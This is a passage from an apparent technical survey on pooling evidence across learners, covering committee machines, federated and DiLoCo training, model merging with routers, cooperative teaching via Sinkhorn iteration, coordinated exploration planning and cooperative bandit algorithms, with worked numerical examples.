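μ = v × (μ₁/v₁ + … + μ_M/v_M).

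This is the division rule for posteriors again. *Distributed Gaussian Processes* (2015) explains that the rule assumes the learners' data are independent once the curve's value at the new point is known. This is usually only approximately true, because the data also depend on the rest of the curve.

Suppose v₀ is 1, and two learners measure the curve without error at the same nearby point. The value there has a correlation of 0.8 with the value they want to predict. Both measure 1, so each predicts 0.8 with a variance of 0.36. A single learner with both measurements would predict the same, since the second measurement adds no information. But the committee machine predicts 0.98 with a variance of 0.22, because it counts the same information twice.

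*Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression* (2018) reduces this problem by giving every learner the same random subset of the data in addition to its own. It then divides out the prediction based on that subset, rather than dividing out the prior. The predictions converge on the right ones as the data grow, but the learners have to share some observations.

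### Local training on similar and different data

Neural networks do not meet the assumptions of most of these theorems, so the drop in performance from combining separately trained models has to be measured. When learners' data are similar, the drop is often small. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo, a relative of federated averaging that also carries momentum from one round to the next. Eight copies of a language model trained on the same kind of text and took 30 local steps between exchanges. Their final loss was 3.9% higher than with an exchange at every step for models with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for models with 2.4 billion. The momentum offsets part of the drop in performance. At the larger size, a single copy trained with DiLoCo had a loss 0.4% lower than one trained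 the ordinary way, and eight copies had a loss about 1.5% higher than that single copy.

The loss can be much larger when the data differ. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested four clients that trained models on engine data. When all four had the same kind of data, the typical error was 15.02 for clients that trained alone, 14.02 for pooled training and 14.16 for federated averaging, which therefore closed 86% of the gap. When the clients' data came from two different sets of engines, pooling reduced the error by more, from 17.92 to 13.77, but federated averaging failed.

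Training fewer parameters can bring federated averaging closer to pooled training. In *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge* (2025), clients with different text trained an 85-million-parameter language model. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, where lower is better. Federated averaging of the whole model reached 115.7, compared with 75.4 for pooled training. Training only a small add-on to a fixed model gave 85.2 with federated averaging and 78.9 with pooled training.

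The evidence on how DiLoCo performs when workers have different data is mixed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a governance review, reports that earlier experiments found no loss of performance. But in *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) gave each of five workers a different language and reached a final loss of 7.91, compared with 7.35 when the workers had similar data. They used a very small model and workers of very different speeds, the fastest of which supplied 58% of the updates. They did not compare the results with pooled training.

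### Merging networks after training

Model merging combines networks after training, often in a single step. Simply averaging their weights can fail even if the networks compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute x as max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), with weights of 1 and −1 in both the hidden and output layers. A second network with the units in the opposite order computes the same function with weights of −1 and 1 in both layers. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network always outputs 0.

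Networks that start from different random weights may have this problem. *TwistedMerge* (2026) reports that plain averaging of such networks performed poorly, and that matching their hidden units before averaging recovered much of the lost accuracy. But matching is not enough when the training data differ. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) merged image classifiers trained on different classes or data sets, and found that a standard matching method was less accurate than plain averaging in every test.

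Most merging therefore starts from copies of one trained model. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, gave four copies of a small multiple-choice model extra training in different skills, such as ignoring misleading instructions. Averaging their weights kept 52% of the specialists' gains. A method called TIES, which keeps only the largest changes and averages those that agree in sign, kept 64%. Two models trained on all the data achieved 120% and 116% of those gains, so they outperformed the specialists at the specialists' own skills. Combining the specialists' predictions kept between 26% and 54%, so averaging weights was not the only source of the loss.

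McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, found no significant difference between merging specialist models and training one model jointly. The specialists were language models with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on easier or harder tasks that involved operating apps. The specialists, the merged models and the jointly trained model all solved between 12% and 16% of the 168 test tasks. But even the unmerged specialists matched the joint model, so the test could not have detected a moderate loss from merging.

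A merged model can also do better than one trained on the pooled data. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), the merged model fitted the training data less well than the jointly trained one but did better on new data. This is consistent with the pooled posterior being optimal, because ordinary training yields a single set of weights, which can overfit. Averaging kept the merged model two to three times closer to its starting point, which may have limited the overfitting.

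Another approach keeps the specialists' main components separate and adds a router, a small component that chooses which of them process each piece of text. Two studies compared this with averaging for language models that started with 7 billion parameters. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, combined a public model with specialists in mathematics, code and educational text. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, combined specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The average test scores, which are not comparable between the two studies, were:

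| Study | Starting model | Averaged weights | Specialists with a router | Trained on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 36.9 | 39.6 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Morrison and colleagues | 31.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 50.5 |

In both studies, averaging achieved less than a third of the improvement from pooled training, while routing achieved about three quarters in the first and over 90% in the second. Averaging also did much worse when the specialists had diverged more. When Morrison and colleagues first gave the specialists long additional training on text from their own fields, the averaged model scored 6.5, far below the starting model.

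Routing also has drawbacks. The combined model is several times larger than any one specialist, and Morrison and colleagues trained the router on a sample of data from every field, about 5% of the fine-tuning data. Shi and colleagues avoided sharing private data by training their router on similar public text.

Comparisons can also hold computing power equal instead of data. *KALAVAI* (2026) found that specialists with a router beat a single model trained with the same amount of computing. Shi and colleagues' routed model also beat a pooled model at equal computing, 47.8 to 46.3, but that pooled model was trained on only half the data. The pooled model trained on all the data scored 51.5 and used twice as much computing.

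## Teaching by chosen examples

In teaching, one learner already holds a conclusion and chooses examples to convey it, whereas every learner in the previous sections held part of the evidence. The receiver knows that the teacher chose the examples.

Communication counts as optimal here if the receiver always recovers the hypothesis the teacher has in mind, which is different from matching the pooled posterior. If the teacher's evidence makes a fault 76% likely, a receiver that matched the pooled posterior would also end at 76%, while one that perfectly learned the hypothesis "faulty" would end at 100%. Communication can be optimal even when the teacher is wrong, because the standard only measures whether the receiver recovers the teacher's hypothesis.

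Good teaching examples differ from random ones. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, consider a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers". Random draws from a finite list, with replacement, are as likely to give 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a receiver shown 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". In their model, the teacher shows data d for hypothesis h with a probability proportional to

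P(receiver infers h from d)^α.

If α is zero, the teacher chooses at random. The larger α is, the more the teacher favours the most effective examples.

### Two coupled equations

Suppose a machine fails either only in hot weather or in any weather. The teacher knows which, and shows the receiver one past failure. This matrix records which failures fit which hypothesis:

| | Fails only in heat | Fails in any weather |
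|---|---|---|
| Failure on a hot day | 1 | 1 |
| Failure on a cold day | 0 | 1 |

Suppose first that the teacher and receiver act independently. The teacher picks at random among the failures that fit the true hypothesis, which means dividing each column by its sum. The receiver spreads its belief evenly over the hypotheses that fit the failure it sees, which means dividing each row by its sum. If the machine fails only in heat, the teacher has to show a hot-day failure, and the receiver gives the right hypothesis a probability of 1/2. If the machine fails in any weather, the receiver gives the right hypothesis a probability of 1/2 after a hot-day failure and 1 after a cold-day failure, or 3/4 on average. The average over the two hypotheses is 0.625.

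Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, call this average the transmission index. If T(d|h) is the teacher's probability of showing d for h, L(h|d) is the receiver's belief in h after seeing d, and there are n hypotheses, the index is

(1/n) × Σ L(h|d) T(d|h),

where the sum runs over all pairs of an example and a hypothesis.

In cooperative inference, each party takes the other's behaviour into account:

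L(h|d) = T(d|h) × P(h) / (sum of the same product over all hypotheses),

T(d|h) = L(h|d) × P(d) / (sum of the same product over all examples).

The first equation is Bayes' rule for a receiver who knows how the teacher chooses. In the second, the teacher favours examples that lead the receiver to h. P(h) is the receiver's prior, and P(d) is the teacher's initial preference among examples.

If both priors are uniform, the parties can solve the equations by dividing every row of the matrix by its sum, then every column, and repeating. This procedure is called Sinkhorn iteration. In the weather example, the first row step gives (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). The second column now holds 1/2 and 1, so the column step turns it into 1/3 and 2/3. A teacher of "any weather" therefore shows a cold-day failure two thirds of the time. The hot-day row is now (1, 1/3), which the next row step turns into (3/4,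 1/4). The receiver has become more inclined to read a hot-day failure as "only in heat", and the process continues:

| Rounds | Belief in "only in heat" after a hot-day failure | Chance that a teacher of "any weather" shows a cold-day failure | Transmission index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parties | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 6/7 | 0.857 |
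| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the limit, the learner takes a hot-day failure to mean "only in heat", because a teacher teaching "any weather" would have shown a cold-day failure. Yang and colleagues define the cooperative index as the transmission index in this limit, so the cooperative index here is 1.

The receiver learns more from the hot-day failure than a central learner could learn from the same failure drawn at random, because the teacher's choice of example is also evidence. If machines that fail in any weather do so equally often on hot and cold days, one random hot-day failure justifies a probability of just 2/3 that the machine fails only in heat.

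### When communication is perfect

Whether the index reaches 1 depends on the matrix's positive diagonals. A positive diagonal pairs each hypothesis with a different example that fits it. For a square matrix and uniform priors, Yang and colleagues prove that a solution exists if there is at least one positive diagonal, and that communication is perfect only if there is exactly one.

Each positive diagonal is a code the two parties could use. The weather example has only one, because the other pairing would make a cold-day failure stand for "only in heat". Suppose instead that the two available failures happened on a hot Monday and a hot Tuesday. Each fits both hypotheses, so Monday could stand for "only in heat" and Tuesday for "any weather", or the reverse. The matrix gives no reason to prefer either code, and the index is 1/2.

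If there is exactly one positive diagonal, the receiver can find it by elimination. At least one example fits only one hypothesis. Once the receiver sets that pair aside, another example fits only one of the remaining hypotheses, and so on. In matrix terms, some reordering of the rows and columns makes the matrix triangular.

An example adapted from Yang and colleagues shows how much a receiver can gain by taking into account how the teacher chooses examples. A machine trips at every load from some threshold upwards, and the threshold is 1, 2 or 3. The records show a run at load 0 and a trip at each of loads 1, 2 and 3 that reaches the threshold. The teacher may show one run and one trip. A trip at load 1 fits only the first threshold, a trip at 2 fits two thresholds, and a trip at 3 fits all three. If the receiver takes the examples literally, the teacher can do no better than show a trip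 exactly at the threshold, which gives an average success of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.611. A cooperating receiver reads a trip at load 3 as threshold 3, since a teacher of a lower threshold would have shown a trip at a lower load. The same reasoning applies to a trip at load 2, so the cooperating receiver's average success is 1.

An older measure, the teaching dimension, is the number of examples a literal receiver needs to identify a hypothesis. It equals the size of the smallest set of examples that fits that hypothesis and no other. If the records also included runs at loads 1 and 2, two examples would be enough to identify any threshold. With the limited records, the teaching dimension of thresholds 2 and 3 is infinite, because every available set of examples also fits a lower threshold. A cooperative receiver can rule out those lower thresholds, so the number of examples it needs is finite.

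### Other matrices and imperfect common ground

Real problems rarely have exactly as many examples as hypotheses. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, prove that Sinkhorn iteration converges for a rectangular matrix of any size, provided every example fits some hypothesis and every hypothesis has some example. It produces one matrix for the teacher and one for the receiver. If the records contain two cold-day failures, for instance, a teacher who wants to convey "any weather" picks one of them at random, and the receiver infers that hypothesis from either. With fewer examples than hypotheses, some hypotheses have to share an example, so communication can't be perfect.

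Some differences between matrices don't affect the result. Each step of the iteration multiplies a whole row or column by one number. Every diagonal has exactly one entry in that row or column, so the products of the entries along the diagonals all change by the same factor, and the ratios between these products, called cross-ratios, stay the same. Two square matrices with the same positive diagonals and the same cross-ratios lead to the same result. So if the teacher thinks hot-day failures are ten times as common under every hypothesis as the receiver does, the two still arrive at the same code.

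Positive diagonals also give a lower bound on the index. The limit is a weighted mixture of the codes, and the parties understand each other whenever both use the same code. With d codes, this happens with probability at least 1/d, so the index is at least 1/d. The index is also at least 1/n for n hypotheses, which a receiver can achieve by guessing.

The 2019 paper describes cooperative inference as stable when the parties' matrices differ slightly. How much this promises becomes clearer if we change the zero in the weather matrix to 0.01, perhaps because a clerk might have entered the wrong date. This creates a second positive diagonal, and the product along it is 0.01, compared with 1 along the first. The limit now has the form (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p), and because the cross-ratio is unchanged,

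p² / (1 − p)² = 1 / 0.01 = 100.

So p is 10/11. When both parties use the altered matrix, the index is p² + (1 − p)², or about 0.835, so a change of one hundredth has reduced the success rate by about a sixth. If only the receiver uses the altered matrix, the success rate is 10/11, or about 0.909.

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto have two stability results, and only the weaker one covers this change. Under the stronger result, changing an entry by any amount has no effect as long as the entry is on no positive diagonal before or after the change. The entry for a hot-day failure under "any weather" meets this condition while the zero stays in place, so it could fall from 1 to 0.1 or rise to 50 and the parties would still understand each other perfectly. Changing the zero to 0.01 does not meet the condition, because the new entry is on a positive diagonal.

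The weaker result, continuity, covers the remaining changes to square matrices with at least one positive diagonal. It guarantees that the effect disappears as the change shrinks to zero, but not how quickly. In the weather example, changing the zero to a small number ε lowers the index by about 2√ε. An ε of 0.0001 still lowers it by two percentage points, which is only about eight times less than the loss from a change a hundred times larger. According to the paper, no general bound in proportion to the change exists. Changes that create a diagonal tend to have a larger effect. In one of the paper's three-by-three examples, raising an entry from 1 to 1.5 moves the solution by 0.034, while raising a zero to 0.5 moves it by 0.155.

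### Uneven priors and greedy teachers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, extend the theory to priors that are not uniform. They treat communication as optimal transport, the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Here the parties have to match a distribution over hypotheses to a distribution over examples. A plan P assigns a probability to each pair of an example and a hypothesis, and its row and column totals must equal the two priors. The best plan minimises

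Σ P(d, h) C(d, h) − (1/λ) × entropy of P.

For the teacher, the cost C(d, h) is high if the receiver is unlikely to infer h from d, or if d is hard to show. The entropy term, weighted by λ, favors plans that spread probability widely. Sinkhorn iteration still finds the plan, but each step now scales the rows or columns to the required totals. Cooperative inference is the case λ = 1.

The priors can prevent perfect communication even when the matrix allows it. Suppose "any weather" has a prior of 3/4, and the prior over examples makes hot-day and cold-day failures equally common. Cold-day failures, which are half of all examples, can stand only for "any weather". That leaves a quarter of all cases in which "any weather" is true but the example must be a hot-day failure. Hot-day failures therefore stand equally often for each hypothesis. On average over the prior, the receiver gives the right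 hypothesis a probability of 3/4.

If the matrix contains zeros, no plan exists for some priors. For example, if "any weather" had a prior of only 1/4, it could not account for cold-day failures in half the cases. Where plans exist, they change continuously with the matrix and both priors. If every entry is positive, they also change smoothly, so when the parties discover a small misunderstanding, they can approximately correct a plan without starting again.

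The parameter λ has the same role as α in the teacher's rule above, and a high value is risky. Suppose two examples and two hypotheses have a matrix with three entries of 1 and a top-left entry of 1.1. At λ = 1, the parties do barely better than chance. At λ = 40, they strongly favour the diagonal through the 1.1, and their success rate rises to 77%. But if the receiver wrongly believes the 1.1 is in the top-right corner, it favours the opposite code, and success falls to 23%. As λ grows further, success falls to zero.

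Many models of teaching and language stop after one or two steps of the iteration. In simulations with 100-by-100 matrices, Wang, Wang and colleagues changed 3% of the entries in one party's matrix and found that success fell more for one-step reasoners than for those who continued to the limit. A teacher who continues to the limit also doesn't need to know how many steps the receiver has taken, because the steps leave the cross-ratios unchanged.

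In data on how people interpret statements about three apples, some of which may be red, people took "some" to mean "not all", as both versions predicted. The versions differed on numbers. Taken literally, "two are red" is also true when all three are. Full iteration treats each number as exact, as people usually do, and has an index of 1. The one-step version has an index of 0.5.

### One example at a time

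Teachers usually give examples in sequence and adjust to what the receiver already believes. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) models this by repeating cooperative inference in every round. The receiver's current belief becomes the prior over hypotheses, and both parties rescale the matrix to match it. The teacher then draws an example, and the receiver updates its belief. The teacher can track this belief throughout if it knows the receiver's initial belief.

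They assume that every entry of the matrix is positive, that there are at least as many examples as hypotheses, and that no two hypotheses have proportional columns. Under these assumptions, the receiver's belief in the true hypothesis converges to 1 in probability, as long as it starts above 0. Ordinary Bayesian learning from random examples also converges, so the advantage of teaching must be that it converges faster.

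With random examples, the log-odds of the truth again grow at the rate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between its column and its closest rival's. The rate for cooperating parties is the divergence calculated after dividing each row by its entry for the true hypothesis and rescaling the columns to sum to one. For the factory sensors, this gives 0.32 per reading, slightly lower than the 0.34 for random readings. Cooperation helps more when the examples a hypothesis usually produces are not very revealing. Suppose 99% of failures happen on hot days under one hypothesis and 50% under the other. If the first is true, a random hot-day failure only about doubles its odds, and the long-run rate is 0.64, compared with 1.61 with a cooperating teacher. If the second is true, the rate is 1.61 with or without cooperation.

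The evidence that teaching is usually faster comes from simulations, not a proof. Wang, Wang and Shafto found that cooperation had the higher long-run rate on average and for most of the random matrices they tried. It was faster for all 100 million square matrices sampled at each size above 17 rows. It was also ahead after both five and thirty rounds in tests with 20-by-20 matrices.

Sequential teaching is more sensitive to misunderstanding than ordinary Bayesian learning, which reaches the truth from any prior that doesn't rule it out. If the receiver's prior differs from the one the teacher assumes, the receiver can become certain of a false hypothesis. Simulations suggest that the risk is small when the priors differ only slightly. The conjectured success rate is at least 1 − ε/q, where ε is the distance between the two priors and q is the probability the teacher assumes the receiver initially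 gives to the truth. If the teacher assumes 50% and the receiver starts at 49%, ε is 0.02 and the conjectured success rate is at least 96%. In a small navigation task, cooperating learners identified the goal from fewer moves than ordinary learners did, but a mismatch between teacher and learner affected them more.

### Tests with people and machines

Program synthesis, in which a computer infers a program from a user's examples, provides a practical test. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that accounts for how users choose examples. It models a user who picks examples for a literal receiver, then applies Bayes' rule to that user's choices, so it takes only the first steps of the full recursion. For example, suppose a user wants to describe an unbroken line on a row of four cells and marks the two middle cells as filled. Four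 lines fit, and a literal receiver gives each a probability of 25%. The system gives 31% to the line that covers just those two cells, more than to any other.

They then asked 48 people to make two versions of the system recreate ten patterns, out of 17,976 possible ones, by placing symbols on a grid. People communicated more efficiently with the version that reasoned about their choices than with the literal one. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) found a similar advantage for rules that describe strings of text. Participants using the literal system had to resort to strings that broke the rule, which they found hard to think of, but they did just as well using only strings that followed the rule when the system reasoned about their choices. This reasoning gets slower as the number of rules grows, and the exact method was too slow for live use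 with 3,500 rules, so *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) replaced it with a precomputed ranking of programs.

A receiver can also mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk on a pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a teacher would walk on the grass to show this, while a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to use either. With an even prior, a robot that sees someone use the pavement and assumes they aren't teaching gives a probability of 2/3 that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes they are teaching is certain that the grass is forbidden, and if they weren't teaching, it is wrong a third of the time.

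They prove that this mistake is never better than the opposite one, in any task where both parties want the same outcome:

1. A literal robot does at least as well with a teaching person as with a person who isn't teaching, because the teacher adapts to that robot.
2. With a person who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as any other, because its assumption is correct.
3. So a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a robot that assumes teaching with a person who isn't.

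Milli and Dragan tested this on paths that 60 people had taken across a grid, some of whom knew that another person would learn from their path. As predicted, the robot that assumed teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, although this difference wasn't significant. One likely reason is that people vary in how much they teach. Estimating how much each person taught did not help.

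These results may differ from those for program synthesis because of feedback. The people who described patterns saw the computer's guess after every example and could adapt to it, while those who walked across the grid saw no response.

Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested language models as teachers in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*. They showed models the path a learner had taken through a network of rewards. The learner knew only some of the links, and the model could reveal one more. The best choice depends on which links the learner seems to be missing, while a simple shortcut is to reveal a link between high rewards. A Bayesian teacher that infers what the learner is missing best explained most models' choices, and most models scored close to that teacher. Some people also inferred what the learner was missing, while others relied on shortcuts and scored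 lower.

Models did not reliably teach better when first asked to list links the learner might not know, although the same exercise had helped people. The experiment tested only the teacher's half of cooperative inference, because the learner was a simple planning program that did not consider why the teacher chose a particular link.

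## Learners that choose what to observe

In most of the earlier sections, the learners' evidence did not depend on their decisions. When learners choose what to observe, to match a central learner they must also gather the evidence a central planner would gather. Perfect sharing of past evidence doesn't guarantee this and can even make it harder, because learners with identical beliefs tend to make identical choices.

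### Exploration redundancy

Suppose two inspectors have shared all their evidence and agree that machine A has a 50% chance of a fault and machine B a 20% chance. The faults are independent. Each inspector has time for one test, which is right 90% of the time. A test's expected information gain is the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The expected gain is 0.53 bits for testing A and 0.36 bits for testing B, so both inspectors test A.

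But a second test of A is worth only 0.21 bits to someone who has the result of the first. The pair gains 0.74 bits, when one test on each machine would have gained 0.89. Wu and colleagues define exploration redundancy as the sum of the gains that the learners expect individually, minus their joint gain:

R = I(θ; o₁) + … + I(θ; oₙ) − I(θ; o₁, …, oₙ).

Here θ is the unknown, oᵢ is what learner i will observe, and I is the mutual information. For the two inspectors, R is 0.53 + 0.53 − 0.74 = 0.32 bits.

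No fusion rule can reduce this redundancy afterwards. Each information gain is the entropy of the observations minus the entropy they would still have if the truth were known. Under conditional independence, the second parts cancel, which leaves

R = H(o₁) + … + H(oₙ) − H(o₁, …, oₙ).

The total correlation measures how well the learners could predict one another's observations before making them. Two tests of A agree 82% of the time, so one largely predicts the other, while a test of A does not help predict a test of B. The total correlation depends only on the shared belief and the plans. A fusion rule combines the results after the learners have carried out those plans, so it cannot add evidence they did not collect.

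Repeating a test is sometimes the best choice. If the tests were right only 70% of the time, a second test of A would provide 0.10 bits and a first test of B only 0.08, so a central planner would also send both inspectors to A. The inspectors' mistake is that each values their own test as if the other inspector were doing nothing.

### Committing to plans in turn

Wu and colleagues correct this by having the learners choose one after another. Each announces its plan, and the next values its options by how much information they would add to the plans already announced. These added gains sum exactly to the joint gain. In the example, the first inspector takes A, and the second takes B because it would add 0.36 bits, while A would add only 0.21.

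Learners that choose in turn don't always find the best combination of observations. Suppose the tests are perfect, each machine has a 50% chance of a fault, and the second inspector can reach only machine A. If the first inspector also picks A, the pair gains one bit of information instead of the two it would gain if the first inspector tested the other machine.

Learners that commit to plans one at a time, in any fixed order, achieve at least half of the largest joint gain available from one candidate plan each. The proof uses diminishing returns. Under conditional independence, a plan never adds more to a larger set of plans than to a smaller one. Suppose the team carried out the best combination of plans on top of its own. Each learner's plan in that combination would add at most what it would have added when that learner chose, and the learner chose a plan that added at least that much.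 The best combination would therefore add no more than the team's own gain, so the gain from the best combination alone is at most twice the team's.

Learners have to announce different things for different kinds of belief. For a normally distributed quantity, the precision a reading adds depends on where the learner measures, not on the value it finds, so the learner can send its expected evidence increment in advance. This doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. At 50%, a test is as likely to raise the log-odds as to lower them by the same amount, so the expected increment is zero, and after receiving it the second inspector would still value a test of A at 0.53 bits. The first inspector instead has to announce how many tests it plans and how accurate they are, and the second then averages over their possible results.

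### Testing fusion and planning separately

Wu and colleagues tested the two corrections in simulations that varied them independently. The robots multiplied their posteriors naively or added evidence increments, and they planned separately or in turn. The researchers tested each combination on the same series of randomly generated environments.

In one task, RockSample, three robots explore a grid with eight rocks. Half the rocks are good on average, and a robot gains 10 points for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one. Sensors become less accurate with distance, and the robots pool their beliefs every five steps. Over 1,000 trials, the averages were:

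| Fusion | Planning | Reward | Times that robots investigated the same rock in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Separate | 28.0 | 11.7 |
| Naive | Separate | 31.4 | 10.2 |
| Corrected | Separate | 31.4 | 10.1 |
| Naive | In turn | 34.2 | 5.7 |
| Corrected | In turn | 34.2 | 5.8 |

Corrected fusion reproduced the pooled posterior almost perfectly but changed neither the reward nor the overlap. Coordination improved both, and its advantage grew to 8.2 points with five robots. Most of the improvement came from the robots announcing which rocks they planned to sample, since a rock can be sampled only once, rather than from better estimates of information gain. In a separate set of 400 trials, correcting the information gains alone reduced the overlap from 10.8 to 10.4, while announcing the rocks alone reduced it to 7.0.

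Fusion did affect the reward when the shared prior was wrong. In one test, the robots assumed that each rock had only an 18% chance of being good, and naive fusion counted this wrong prior again in every round. Correcting this repeated counting raised the reward from 26.5 to 30.9 and the accuracy of the robots' beliefs from 72% to 95%.

A second task isolates the value of information, because the robots have nothing to collect. Three robots with a limited travel budget map a quantity that varies across a square, such as temperature. Wu and colleagues used simulated fields that fitted the robots' model, and a real temperature field based on 53 sensors in a laboratory. The typical errors over 100 runs were:

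| Method | Simulated fields | Real field |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fusion, separate planning | 0.727 | 0.731 |
| Naive fusion, planning in turn | 0.564 | 0.684 |
| Corrected fusion, separate planning | 0.330 | 0.589 |
| Corrected fusion, planning in turn | 0.129 | 0.354 |
| Covariance intersection, planning in turn | 0.134 | 0.343 |
| Each robot explores the area nearest to it | 0.131 | 0.292 |
| Fixed back-and-forth route | 0.310 | 0.357 |

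Here fusion mattered even when the prior was correct. Naive fusion makes the robots overconfident, so they soon estimate there is little left to learn and stop exploring. A fusion rule can't remove redundancy from plans the robots have already carried out, but it affects the belief they use to make their next plans.

Covariance intersection, the cautious rule for unknown correlations, and a simple geometric division of the square were both about as accurate as exact fusion. On the real field, the geometric division was clearly the best method, and planning by information gain did no better than a fixed route. The robots' model could not represent how sharply the real temperatures varied, so their estimates of information gain were unreliable. The geometric division avoided this problem because it spread the robots out without using the model. The real data came from a single ten-minute period,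 so the ranking might differ on other data.

A third task, in which robots foraged for apples, compared planning in turn with a central planner that tried every combination of candidate plans. When each site held at most one apple, planning in turn earned 98% of the central planner's reward with two robots and 91% with four. When robots could harvest the same sites repeatedly and had to learn their yields, planning in turn earned 81% with two robots and 73% with four. Trying every combination took about ten times longer with each added robot, while the time needed to plan in turn grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

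### Sharing results in bandit problems

Observing often means giving up a more rewarding action. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Its regret is the expected reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. A team's regret is compared with that of one learner that makes all the team's choices.

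Suppose two treatments succeed 50% and 60% of the time. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that a learner that does well whatever the success rates must choose the worse treatment about ln(T)/0.0204 times in T choices, when T is large. The 0.0204 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two treatments' results. Each such choice yields 0.1 fewer successes on average, so by this formula a learner loses about 45 successes over 10,000 choices. Ten learners that work alone lose about 450 in total. One learner that makes all 100,000 choices loses about 56, because the loss grows with the logarithm of the number of choices.

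A team matches the single learner exactly if its members take turns and share each result immediately, because each member can then make the choice the single learner would have made next. If N members choose at the same time, they can't use one another's latest results. With a standard deterministic rule, they all try the same arm, so they may try a poor arm up to N − 1 extra times. For ten learners and the two treatments, the team loses at most 0.9 additional successes this way, however long they continue.

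Short delays also add little regret. *One More Step Towards Reality*, a 2021 paper on cooperative bandits with imperfect communication, considers messages that arrive after a random but bounded delay. The team's extra regret is at most of order √(N log T) + log T, because it depends on how many results are in transit at once. In *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents* (2022), the regret bound grows in proportion to the delay at first, but when delays become arbitrarily long, it is no better than the bound for learners that do not cooperate.

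In a sparse network, the loss depends on how many learners are out of one another's reach. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy Tails* (2020) bounds the team's regret at order αK ln T for K arms, where α is the size of the largest group of learners in which no two are close enough to exchange messages. Closeness is measured in links. If all N learners are within reach of one another, α is 1 and the bound has the same form as for a single learner, but if none are, α is N and cooperation brings no improvement. In a star network of ten learners, α is 9 if messages travel one link and 1 if they travel two.

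The learners do not have to communicate continually. In earlier leader-follower methods, total communication did not grow over time, but some individuals had more regret than necessary. Fully distributed methods avoided this excess regret, but their total communication grew over time. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, achieve optimal regret for both the group and each individual, up to constant factors, with total communication that does not grow over time.

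Cooperation helps even if the payoffs follow no fixed distribution. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, let learners use messages that have travelled at most d links and discard older ones. They bound the average regret per learner by a quantity of order

√((d + 1 + Kα/N) × T ln K),

where α now counts learners that are more than d links apart. A larger d brings in more information, which lowers α, but the information is older. With d set to √K, the bound is about K^(1/4)√T in any connected network with at least about √K learners, compared with √(KT) for a learner alone. For 10,000 arms, that is ten times lower, ignoring constants and logarithms.

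### Randomised beliefs

In a bandit problem, every choice produces a result immediately, whereas in reinforcement learning an informative result may come only after a long sequence of actions. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) study learners that explore copies of the same unknown environment in parallel and share all their data in real time. They argue that such learners need to adapt to new data, stick to a plan long enough to learn from it, and explore different things, and that two common methods do not meet all three needs.

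Optimistic learners act as if the most favourable plausible version of the environment were true. Given the same data, they all choose the same action. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy tested them on ten routes with an unknown reward at the end of each. The learners all took the most uncertain route first and moved to the next only when enough results had come back.

Other learners draw a new plausible version of the environment at random from the shared posterior before every action, so they explore different things but don't stick to a plan. In another test, learners start in the middle of a corridor with 100 positions. One end has a large reward and the other a large penalty, but the learners don't know which is which. A learner that redraws at every step is as likely to turn back as to continue, so it has about one chance in 10,000 of reaching either end in the 150 steps allowed. The average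 regret did not improve even with a very large number of learners.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy propose seed sampling, in which each learner draws random numbers, its seed, once and keeps them. If the shared belief about a route's reward has mean μ and standard deviation s, a learner acts as if the reward were

μ + zs,

where z is the number it drew for that route. A learner with z = 1.5 stays optimistic about the route and one with z = −1 stays pessimistic, so they set off in different directions and keep going. As the team's data accumulate, s shrinks and their estimates converge.

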